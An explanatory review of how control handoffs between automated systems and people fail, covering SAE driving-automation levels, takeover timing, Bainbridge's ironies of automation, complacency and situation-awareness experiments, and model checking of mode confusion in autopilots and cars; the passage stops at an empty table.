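# How handing control between machines and people fails in emergencies

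## What a handoff is and the four ways it fails

A handoff is the transfer of a control task or a decision between a machine and a person, in either direction. Automated systems that steer cars, fly aircraft or hold ships on course all work within limits, and somebody has to take over when a system reaches its limit. Most handoffs are uneventful, as when a driver presses a button to have the car keep its lane and presses it again a few miles later to take back the steering. In an emergency, the machine tends to hand over control just when the task has become hard, and the person taking over may have been doing something else for the past twenty minutes.

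Much of the vocabulary comes from research on cars. A takeover request is a signal, such as a chime or a flashing symbol, telling the driver of an automated vehicle to resume control. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering association SAE International, calls this signal a "request to intervene". The time budget is the time from the request until the system can no longer handle the driving or the car reaches the hazard. Takeover time is the time from the request until the driver starts driving manually.

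Researchers start and stop timing handoffs at different points. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two definitions of when a driver "starts to drive". Some experimenters stop timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel, while others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. Researchers also define the time budget differently. Liang and colleagues count the time to the system's detected limit, assuming that the car holds its lane and speed, whereas Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, count from the onset of an event to the impending crash. Two experiments with a reported time budget of seven seconds may therefore have given their drivers different amounts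 of time.

A mode is a state of the machine that determines what it controls and how it treats the operator's inputs. When a driver lifts her foot from the accelerator, for example, the car slows if cruise control is off and holds its set speed if cruise control is on. Mode confusion means that the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in.

### Who watches the road and who must respond

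SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Three of them matter most for handoffs.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must act when the automation reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The car | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once and perhaps without warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car | The person in the driver's seat, after a takeover request or an obvious fault |
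| 4, high automation | The car | The car | The car |

A Level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, and the driver has to watch for the rest. The system may not react to a stopped lorry even though nothing in it has broken. This is a silent failure, in which the automation no longer handles the situation but gives no warning.

At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay "receptive", which SAE International's standard compares to being able to notice a fire alarm without listening for it. The person must also respond to obvious faults that trigger no takeover request, such as a blown tyre that pulls the car to one side, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. After a takeover request, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds", but SAE International gives no more exact figure.

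At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. If nobody takes over, the car carries out a fallback manoeuvre to reach a safer state, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on its hazard lights.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intended. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level, and that the standard imposes no requirements. A Level 3 label therefore means that the designers intended to leave enough time for a takeover. Whether they succeeded has to be determined empirically.

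Drivers may also stop watching if they believe their car is more automated than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues cite truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 features and let their attention lapse. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that Level 2 is safe only if the human supervisor can intervene effectively, and that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems.

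### Control, belief about control, and responsibility

A handoff can separate three things that usually go together: control of the vehicle, the belief that one is in control, and responsibility for the outcome. Suppose a driver reaching for her coffee nudges the steering wheel and switches off the automatic steering. She believes the car is steering, but neither she nor the car is, and the police will hold her responsible if it leaves the road.

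The word "control" has different meanings in engineering, law and ordinary speech, and SAE International strongly discourages using it loosely. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority over the car. For handoffs, a narrow, physical definition is enough: control belongs to the person or machine whose inputs the steering, brakes and engine are following at that moment. Under this definition, control can belong to the machine, the person, both at once if their inputs conflict, or neither.

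Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Automated driving at Level 3"), describes how a handoff can leave no one driving the car. A Level 3 system switches itself off a set time after asking the driver to take over, because its designers assume that the driver will notice the request promptly, understand the situation and take control. The handoff fails if the driver misses the request, or hears it but is still working out what to do when the time runs out. The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard describes a backstop for this case, a controlled stop in the current lane, but as something that a vehicle "may" have.

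Responsibility follows different rules again. SAE International defines roles by the design of the system and the instructions to the user, whatever the user is actually doing. A person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still, in the standard's terms, the "fallback-ready user". This is consistent, even if it sounds absurd, because the standard describes a division of labour and leaves legal duties to legislators and courts. But a person's role doesn't show whether they were able to fill it. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an average driver can stay vigilant, as Tesla's Autopilot requires, while the system does most of the driving. They cite analyses of crashes in which the supposed human error may have originated in a designer's wrong assumption about people.

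### Four ways of failing

In a late handoff, control or a warning reaches the person with too little time left to prevent the harm. For example, a cook leaves milk on a hob that has a boil-over alarm. The alarm sounds when the foam is already at the rim, and she is still crossing the kitchen when the milk spills.

In an unnoticed handoff, control passes to a person who believes that the machine, or another person, still has it. For example, a driver on a motorway touches the brake, which cancels the cruise control, and then rests his foot on the floor. He doesn't notice the car slowing until a van is close behind him.

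In a wrong selection, the person or the machine picks the wrong mode, answer or target, and the system acts on that choice before anyone corrects it. For example, an office worker types the first letters of a colleague's name, the mail program fills in a client's address, and she presses send before reading it.

In a blocked override, the person sees the problem and tries to intervene, but the system resists, repeats its action or does not respond. For example, a man notices his printer has started on the wrong 300-page document and presses cancel, but the printer already has the pages in memory and keeps printing.

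These failures are worth separating because they need different remedies. An earlier alarm would have saved the milk, but it would not have helped the man at the printer, who knew what was wrong and needed a button that cut the motor. The driver on the motorway needed a signal he could not overlook when the cruise control dropped out, and the email needed a short delay before sending. Real accidents can combine several of these failures. An operator who selects the wrong mode may hand over a task without knowing it, discover this late, and then struggle to override a machine that is still following the earlier instruction. In such a case it helps to establish the order of events, because a remedy aimed at the last step may come too late.

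### Why an alert person may be unable to intervene

To intervene, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Each step takes time, and some take longer than they appear to from outside. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready to drive hardly changed from one situation to another. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex. So a driver can be holding the wheel, and look ready on a cabin camera, while she is still working out which lane is free.

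A takeover request that comes 7 seconds before impact can leave the driver less than 5 seconds to start braking if she is to stop in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry. When the request comes, the lorry is 210 metres away. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 64 metres to stop (30² ÷ (2 × 7)). If it holds its speed until the driver acts, she must start braking within 146 metres, which the car covers in 4.9 seconds. A driver who brakes after 6 seconds has taken over within the time budget but still hits the lorry at nearly 80 km/h.

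Liang and colleagues express the general point as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time designers add beyond what the driver needs to take over, and the driver has to brake or swerve within it. In the example it must be at least 2.1 seconds, but the slow driver had one second left. Designers cannot simply make the budget very long, because drivers may mistake a request that comes too early for a false alarm and ignore it.

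A supervisor can also be alert but no longer follow the situation well enough to act at once, a condition psychologists call being "out of the loop". Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of safety drivers, who sit in experimental vehicles to catch the software's mistakes. As the software improves, they have to step in less often, so their vigilance fades and they come to expect that a sign of danger is a false alarm. Engineers also correct the faults that safety drivers report, which are the ones that are easy to spot, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones that safety drivers are badly placed to catch.

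Last, the controls have to respond. SAE International expects Level 2 and 3 systems to disengage as soon as the user requests it, but a Level 4 system may delay. If the passenger asks to take over in a tight curve, the car may give up the steering gradually, as her inputs show that she is driving. In a close convoy, it may leave the convoy first, because a human driver may be unable to manage such small gaps. These delays are sensible ways to protect the passenger, but they share a mechanism with the blocked override, and can trap her if the system has not detected a danger that she can see.

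### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the best way to find causes. A researcher can show a film to half the drivers, leave the other half idle, send both groups the same takeover request and attribute the difference in their responses to the film. But simulator experiments are artificial, because drivers know that they are in a study and that no one will be hurt. Liang and colleagues compare an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across published studies with one of 1.14 seconds in manufacturers' records of real cars, and they treat the gap as a reason for caution in applying simulator results to the road. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the use of simulators, since the drivers and situations may also have differed. Averages also hide the slow responders, who matter most for safety. Most takeover times are short but some are much longer, so a time budget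 based on the mean is too short for the slowest drivers.

A formal model of a control panel lists every mode and every input that changes the mode. An analyst can use it to prove that two different states look identical to the operator, even if no operator has ever encountered those states. The proof does not indicate how often operators will encounter them.

Accident investigators work backward from one event to its causes. With recorder data, wreckage and interviews, they can often establish to the second which mode was active, what the display showed and when somebody touched the controls. No experiment offers that combination of real danger and detail. It is harder to establish what the operator believed, especially if he died, and investigators usually have to infer it from what he did. They also see mainly events that ended badly. If a hundred other crews met the same confusing display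 and sorted it out in time, investigators may have no record of it. Court rulings also rest on single events, and judges ask who had a duty to act, which they can sometimes settle without deciding exactly how the handoff failed.

Field data, such as crash registers and recordings of ordinary driving, can show how common a pattern is, but they usually lack a comparison group. Suppose that in 60 of 100 crashes with partial automation switched on, the driver was looking away. To interpret that number, we need to know how often drivers look away and do not crash, and how often similar drivers crash on the same roads without the automation. The second comparison is difficult because people tend to switch these systems on where driving is easy. A motorway in good weather has few crashes per mile with or without automation, so a raw comparison with all driving will make the automation look safer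 than it is. Standards for this work are still unsettled, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, which is meant to recommend how analysts should judge automated vehicles already in traffic, is a working draft.

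## Theory and laboratory studies of people who supervise machines

The usual explanation of why supervisors struggle to take over from machines comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control. Bainbridge argued that designers who automate most of a job can leave the operator with a task that only someone doing the whole job could perform. A psychologist, she based the argument on earlier studies of plant operators, pilots and memory rather than on an experiment of her own. Other researchers have since tested parts of it in the laboratory.

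### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" observes that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him from the system. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave him the rest. Because nobody designed those remaining tasks as a job for a person, they can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator is generally left to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

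Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level, he makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a novice. He will then have trouble diagnosing the fault, because he can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so he also needs more skill than normal.

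Knowledge of how the plant behaves suffers in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

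The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process and work out what is likely to happen next and how they will have to respond. An operator who must take over in a hurry has not had that time and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was partly impossible. Citing experiments Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions as they happen, because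 the computer works faster and weighs more factors, which is often why the designers installed it. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

If these premises hold, the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. But training solves only part of the problem. Simulator practice can maintain an operator's skill, but she still won't know from it what the plant has been doing for the past half hour, and instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

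Bainbridge therefore matched the remedy to the speed of the failure. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it. If the process can safely run for several minutes while someone works out what is wrong, a person can handle the failure. For somewhat faster failures, people can use heavily practised responses to gain time. If things go wrong within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A driver with a seven-second time budget is close to this last case.

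Two later papers usefully extend Bainbridge's argument, but neither tests whether supervision has the effects she described. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted. Bainbridge had also remarked that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) develops a similar point, that engineers use training, procedures and automation to reduce variation in how people work, although those measures depend on people adapting.

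### Overreliance and loss of vigilance

Two problems that look the same from outside can make a supervisor miss a failure. One is loss of vigilance, in which her attention flags after a long watch. The other is overreliance, in which she trusts the machine and looks elsewhere.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten minutes for others.

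*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on this work, describes the procedure for 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in each of which the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre. At high reliability the software caught 14 of them and left two for the participant. At low reliability it caught nine and left seven. Half of the constant-reliability group always worked at high reliability and half at low. The variable group alternated between the two, so on average both groups had the same number of malfunctions to catch.

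The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In all 11 later blocks, the variable group caught more of what the software missed. Its detection rate exceeded 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant group improved but still did not match the variable group.

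Fatigue is a poor explanation, because both groups sat through the same sessions. When participants in the 1993 study had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. They were able to watch the gauges but neglected them when they had other work and the software behaved consistently, which points to overreliance. The study doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because its participants had something to catch every few minutes, while the operator of a well-run plant may wait months.

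The experimenters had told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, and a missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. Attending mostly to the manual tasks seems fairly sensible under those conditions, though Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect "complacency", which makes it sound like a character flaw.

Surprisingly, participants whose software missed seven malfunctions per block did not perform significantly differently from those whose software missed two, although with only 24 people spread over the conditions, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. Both failure rates were also far higher than those of real equipment, since even the better software missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also do harm at reliabilities between 99 and 100 per cent, but they did not test any in that range.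 The results do not justify making machines fail occasionally to keep people alert, and Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a system that did this.

Overreliance can also lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept an automated suggestion and ignore evidence against it. In one experiment, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. In another experiment, pilots were just as prone to the bias when a second crew member was beside them. The response to the engine alert was a wrong selection, unlike the missed malfunctions, which were unnoticed handoffs.

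### Loss of understanding

A supervisor who is out of the loop lacks situation awareness, psychologists' term for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people take over when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The researchers varied how decisions were divided between person and program, then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

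Endsley and Kiris judged that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to look up distances and compare alternatives, and will remember some of that when the program fails, while someone who watches a program choose can follow every step without doing this work. The finding supports Bainbridge's premise about current knowledge. The cause is an inference, because automation can also change the feedback people receive and lead them to look away, and either could reduce awareness.

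If passive processing is the problem, leaving people a real decision should help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under partial than under full automation, and their tracking errors were largest under manual control.

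### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's premise that operators' skills fade is plausible, but these experiments barely test it. The plant studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They showed that skill matters, and she added the claim that monitoring erodes it. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow operators for months or years and compare those who regularly practise manual control with those who do not.

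The closest laboratory test is a separate experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues. Twenty-four young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again for ten minutes. They repeated this sequence four times. They performed about as well after the automated block as before it. Only six people had any given task automated, so the experiment could have missed a small loss, and ten minutes is far too short for a skill to decay. Still, the result suggests that a brief period of automation is fairly harmless.

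Operators themselves may want to keep practicing their manual skills. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She proposed giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

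If people recover better when they have stayed involved, they should recover less well as machines do more. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also covered a later one. In a hospital, a machine might flag an abnormal heart rhythm, diagnose the cause, recommend a drug and deliver it through a pump.

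For each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the more automated system always scored higher and −1 if it always scored lower. It depends only on the order of the results, so a tau of −1 for recovery could come from a total collapse or from a slight but reliable slowing.

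| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

On average, more automation helped while it worked and hurt once it failed. The evidence for harm is much weaker than the evidence for benefit. Of the nine experiments that measured recovery from failure, five found worse recovery with more automation, two found no relation, and two found better recovery, one of them barely. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the researchers predicted harm, but a two-tailed test would double the p-value for recovery to 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

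Individual experiments also disagree sharply. Endsley and Kiris's study has a tau of −0.84 for both recovery and situation awareness. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a dynamic control task, has a tau close to zero for recovery and 0.60 for situation awareness, meaning that people tended to understand the situation better when the machine did more.

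Onnasch and colleagues found that harm was most likely when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing the action. If they are right, designers should worry less about how much is automated and more about whether the person or the machine chooses the action. The finding fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since a person who still has to choose must keep thinking about the situation.

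Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that results from students doing laboratory tasks are weak evidence about how experts perform in complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and those four showed no consistent pattern. More automation improved routine performance in the study with airline pilots, worsened it in the study with military personnel, who were doing a task outside their expertise, and made no difference in the other two.

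Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Routine performance and workload did not change with the level of automation. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

These results are a good reason not to apply the laboratory average to a nuclear control room, but they are much weaker evidence that experts recover well. Of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning compared, only the one with air traffic controllers has a result for manual performance after the automation failed, and its tau was zero. Better awareness during normal operation might help nuclear operators in a breakdown, but the comparison doesn't include a measure of how they coped with one.

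Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that "more automation" is a meaningful quantity in complex work. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined fixed levels of cockpit automation for their pilots. Several airlines abandoned the levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked from less to more automated. At a workshop for petroleum engineers, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful in designing automated drilling, and nobody did.

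Among the defenders, David Kaber, whose position paper prompted the exchange, accepted that individual experiments conflict. But he wanted more detailed models and saw no better tool to offer designers. Wickens, who worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a model that predicts badly. That is fair, although a model that fails as a design tool can still describe a real average tendency.

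Some recent work omits this dispute. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the meta-analysis as showing "clear trade-offs", which overstates its evidence on recovery. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe mixed findings in research on cars, both on workload and on glances away from the road. Even within the meta-analysis, more automation does not *always* worsen recovery. Whether it usually does so for trained professionals remains open, because few experiments have tested how they respond when the automation fails.

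### Too much automation or too little feedback

The psychologist Donald Norman argued in *The 'Problem' of Automation* (1990) that the fault lay in inappropriate feedback and interaction, not in the amount of automation. He compared a captain who hands the aircraft to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Both captains are out of the loop. But if the aircraft keeps pulling to one side, the first officer is likely to mention the growing corrections, whereas an autopilot may keep correcting without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit.

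Bainbridge had noticed the same danger. Automatic control, she wrote, can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that the operator sees no trend until the process is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor the process for unusual movements. She and Norman differ mainly on whether better feedback would be enough. On Norman's view, a well-informed supervisor of a highly automated system should be able to cope, while on Bainbridge's, the supervisor would notice the failure promptly but still lack recent practice, and might not have enough time to respond.

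The complacency experiments give some support to each explanation. When the software missed a malfunction, a green light marked "OK" stayed on above the gauges, which was worse than no feedback. A warning light would presumably have prevented most of the misses. But the constant and variable groups had the same display and still performed very differently, so poor feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Endsley and Kiris's results are harder to attribute to one cause, because handing decisions to a program can reduce both what people do and what they see. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the display and the amount of automation independently, then make the automation fail.

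*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, applies her argument to companies that have AI agents do office work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. The parallel is reasonable, but the commentary has no measurements to support it. One of Bainbridge's requirements would be particularly awkward for these companies to meet. She held that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. A company that bought an agent to do a day's work in ten minutes would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

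## Formal analysis of mode confusion

Norman blamed inappropriate feedback for much of the trouble people have with automation. An analyst can find some of these problems in a design before anyone uses it by describing every mode of the machine and what the operator believes about those modes. A computer then searches for a sequence of events after which the operator's beliefs no longer match the machine's actual mode. Researchers developed the method on airliner cockpits, where autopilots repeatedly did things pilots had not expected.

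### Mode errors in the cockpit

A person makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Psychologists first studied these errors in simple devices such as word processors, which respond only to what the user does. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that this definition was too narrow for modern airliners. An autopilot can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the pilot entered earlier. The aircraft can therefore end up in the wrong mode without the pilot doing anything at the time, and her error is failing to step in.

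The same input can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods described an airliner with at least three ways into "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. One way was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously set altitude. They thought a pilot had done this unknowingly before a crash at Bangalore in 1990. In another cockpit, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window, so 2,500 feet per minute looked much like 2.5 degrees. Investigators suspected this kind of mix-up in the crash of Air Inter Flight 148.

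Sarter and Woods tested how well 20 airline pilots understood such systems by having them fly a simulated mission full of unusual events. During an aborted take-off, 13 pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he had simply followed the standard procedure. When the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision, 14 suggested at least one method that would not have worked. The researchers chose these events to expose gaps in knowledge, so the figures don't show how often pilots get into difficulty on ordinary flights.

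An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then they may have little time to take over and recover. Woods and Sarter added that most of these breakdowns have no serious consequences, largely because experienced crews find ways around them.

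### Running two models side by side

A state machine describes the states a thing can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A turnstile, for example, is locked until someone inserts a coin, then unlocked until someone walks through. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed writing both the automation and the operator's mental model as state machines, feeding them the same events and checking whether their states continue to match. If there are finitely many states, a computer can explore every state that any sequence of events can reach, a technique called model checking. Simulator tests with a real pilot are more realistic than a model of a pilot with two or three beliefs, but they can cover only a small fraction of the sequences.

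Rushby demonstrated the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. Air traffic control had cleared one captain to climb to 5,000 feet. He entered that altitude, which armed a limit that would make the autopilot level off there. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a "capture" mode to level off smoothly, which disarmed the limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This took the autopilot out of capture mode, and because the limit was disarmed, the autopilot had no instruction to stop climbing. The only sign that the limit was gone was that one display window had changed from "ALT" to blank.

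As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed and then disarmed, so he misread the cause even after seeing the result. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby's imaginary pilot has one belief, that a limit is set or that it isn't. She thinks that a limit, once set, stays set until the aircraft reaches the altitude or she cancels it. The autopilot has two variables, its current climbing or levelling mode and whether the limit is armed. Pilot and autopilot agree as long as this condition holds:

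pilot believes a limit is set = (limit is armed OR autopilot is in capture mode)

Rushby ran the search with a program called Murφ. In 0.24 seconds it produced a sequence of three events that broke the condition, in which the pilot arms the limit, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

Rushby already knew about this incident, so finding it again is weak evidence that the method works. The search was more useful for checking repairs. Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same autopilot by hand, suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft was level, though they warned that the change might have side effects. Rushby made the change, searched again, and found that a pilot who told the aircraft to hold its current altitude partway through the climb would erase the limit while believing it was still set. He altered the design so that holding an altitude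 only suspended the limit. The next search showed that a pilot who pressed the altitude button again during capture would think she had cancelled the limit, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made the button inactive during capture, and a search of all seven reachable states found no further disagreement.

He did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so his results apply to a simplified design. His models had 7 to 14 states, but engineers who check computer hardware and communication protocols routinely search tens of millions.

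Degani and Heymann applied a similar formal approach to what the operator sees. Rushby cites their analysis of an autopilot then in service, whose displays could leave pilots unable to predict the result of certain actions. Degani and Heymann also looked for ways to generate a suitable interface automatically from a description of the machine. A display can omit much of the machine's internal detail, but it must distinguish between two states if the operator needs to act differently in them.

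### A car that stops steering

The same search is small enough to do by hand for a simple car. The car's control system has three states: off, speed control only, and speed control plus steering. The driver thinks the system is either off or on, and that the car steers whenever it is on. She turns it on with a button and off with the brake. She doesn't know that a firm push on the steering wheel cancels the steering and leaves the speed control running.

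| Event | Car: off | Car: speed only | Car: speed and steering | Driver believes "off" | Driver believes "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | Speed and steering | Speed and steering | No change | On | No change |
| Pushes the wheel firmly | No change | No change | Speed only | No change | No change |
| Brakes | No change | Off | Off | No change | Off |

The car's three states and the driver's two possible beliefs make six pairs. The safety condition is that the car must be steering whenever the driver believes the system is on. The search begins with the system off and the driver believing it is off. Pushing the wheel or braking changes nothing in this pair. Pressing the button makes the car control both speed and steering, and the driver now believes the system is on, so this pair is safe. If she then brakes, the system turns off and she believes it is off. But if she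 pushes the wheel instead, the car controls only speed while she still believes the system is on. The safety condition fails because nobody is steering.

To finish the search, the analyst tries every event from this dangerous pair. Another push changes nothing, the button restores the steering, and the brake turns everything off. No event leads to a new pair, so three of the six pairs are reachable and one of those is dangerous.

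The driver who nudged the wheel while reaching for her coffee would end up in this dangerous pair. Suppose she is on a straight motorway at 108 km/h, and the nudge leaves the car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane. The car drifts sideways at about half a metre per second (30 m/s × sin 1°). If the lane marking is 90 centimetres away, the car reaches it in 1.7 seconds. She could restore the steering with the button, but she has no reason to press it because the car keeps its speed and feels much as it did before.

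The example resembles the Tesla Model 3. According to its manual, turning the wheel with even slight force cancels Autosteer, the automatic steering, but leaves cruise control active. Unlike the imaginary car, the Model 3 sounds chimes when this happens, and the steering icon turns grey or disappears. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA classed 111 of 956 crashes as involving inadvertent steering overrides.

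### Three repairs and their side effects

One repair is to cancel both functions together, so that a firm push turns the whole system off. This makes the "speed only" state unreachable, but the search still finds a problem. The driver doesn't know that she has cancelled anything, so she believes the system is on when it is off, and again nobody is steering. The repair helps because a car without speed control slows down. The analyst represents this by adding a rule that the driver changes her belief to "off" when she feels the car slow. She now corrects her mistake, whereas in the original design it could last until the car left the lane. The state machines can't show whether she will notice within 1.7 seconds.

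Tesla has offered a version of this repair. Its *Autopilot Features* describes a "Single Pull" setting, in which one pull of the lever starts cruise control and steering together. According to the vendor Shop4Tesla, cancelling the steering in this setting returns the car directly to manual driving. NHTSA also records that Tesla said a recall remedy was intended partly to reduce mode confusion.

Alternatively, the car could resume steering automatically when the driver stops pushing the wheel. In the transition table, this adds the event "lets go of the wheel", which moves the car from "speed only" back to "speed and steering". The driver who knocked the wheel is then safe as soon as she moves her arm, provided the car can still return to its lane. Rushby's suspended altitude limit works the same way, since the machine pauses the function instead of cancelling it.

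Automatic resumption causes trouble for a driver who instead believes that a firm push turns everything off. Suppose he swerves around a piece of tyre on the road and expects to go on steering by himself. When he relaxes his grip, the car begins to steer again. If he wants to stay near the edge of the lane to avoid more debris, he and the car may pull in different directions. The repair that prevents an unnoticed handoff for one driver could therefore produce something close to a blocked override for the other.

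The car could also announce the change with an unmistakable alert. The analyst then adds a rule that the driver believes the system is off once she has taken in the alert, so she steers. But a driver who knows of only two states may assume that the speed control is off too and expect the car to slow before the next bend. The alert therefore has to convey both that the steering is off and that the car is still holding its speed, in effect teaching her the third state.

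| Design | Driver unaware that a push cancels steering | Driver who thinks a push cancels everything |
|---|---|---|
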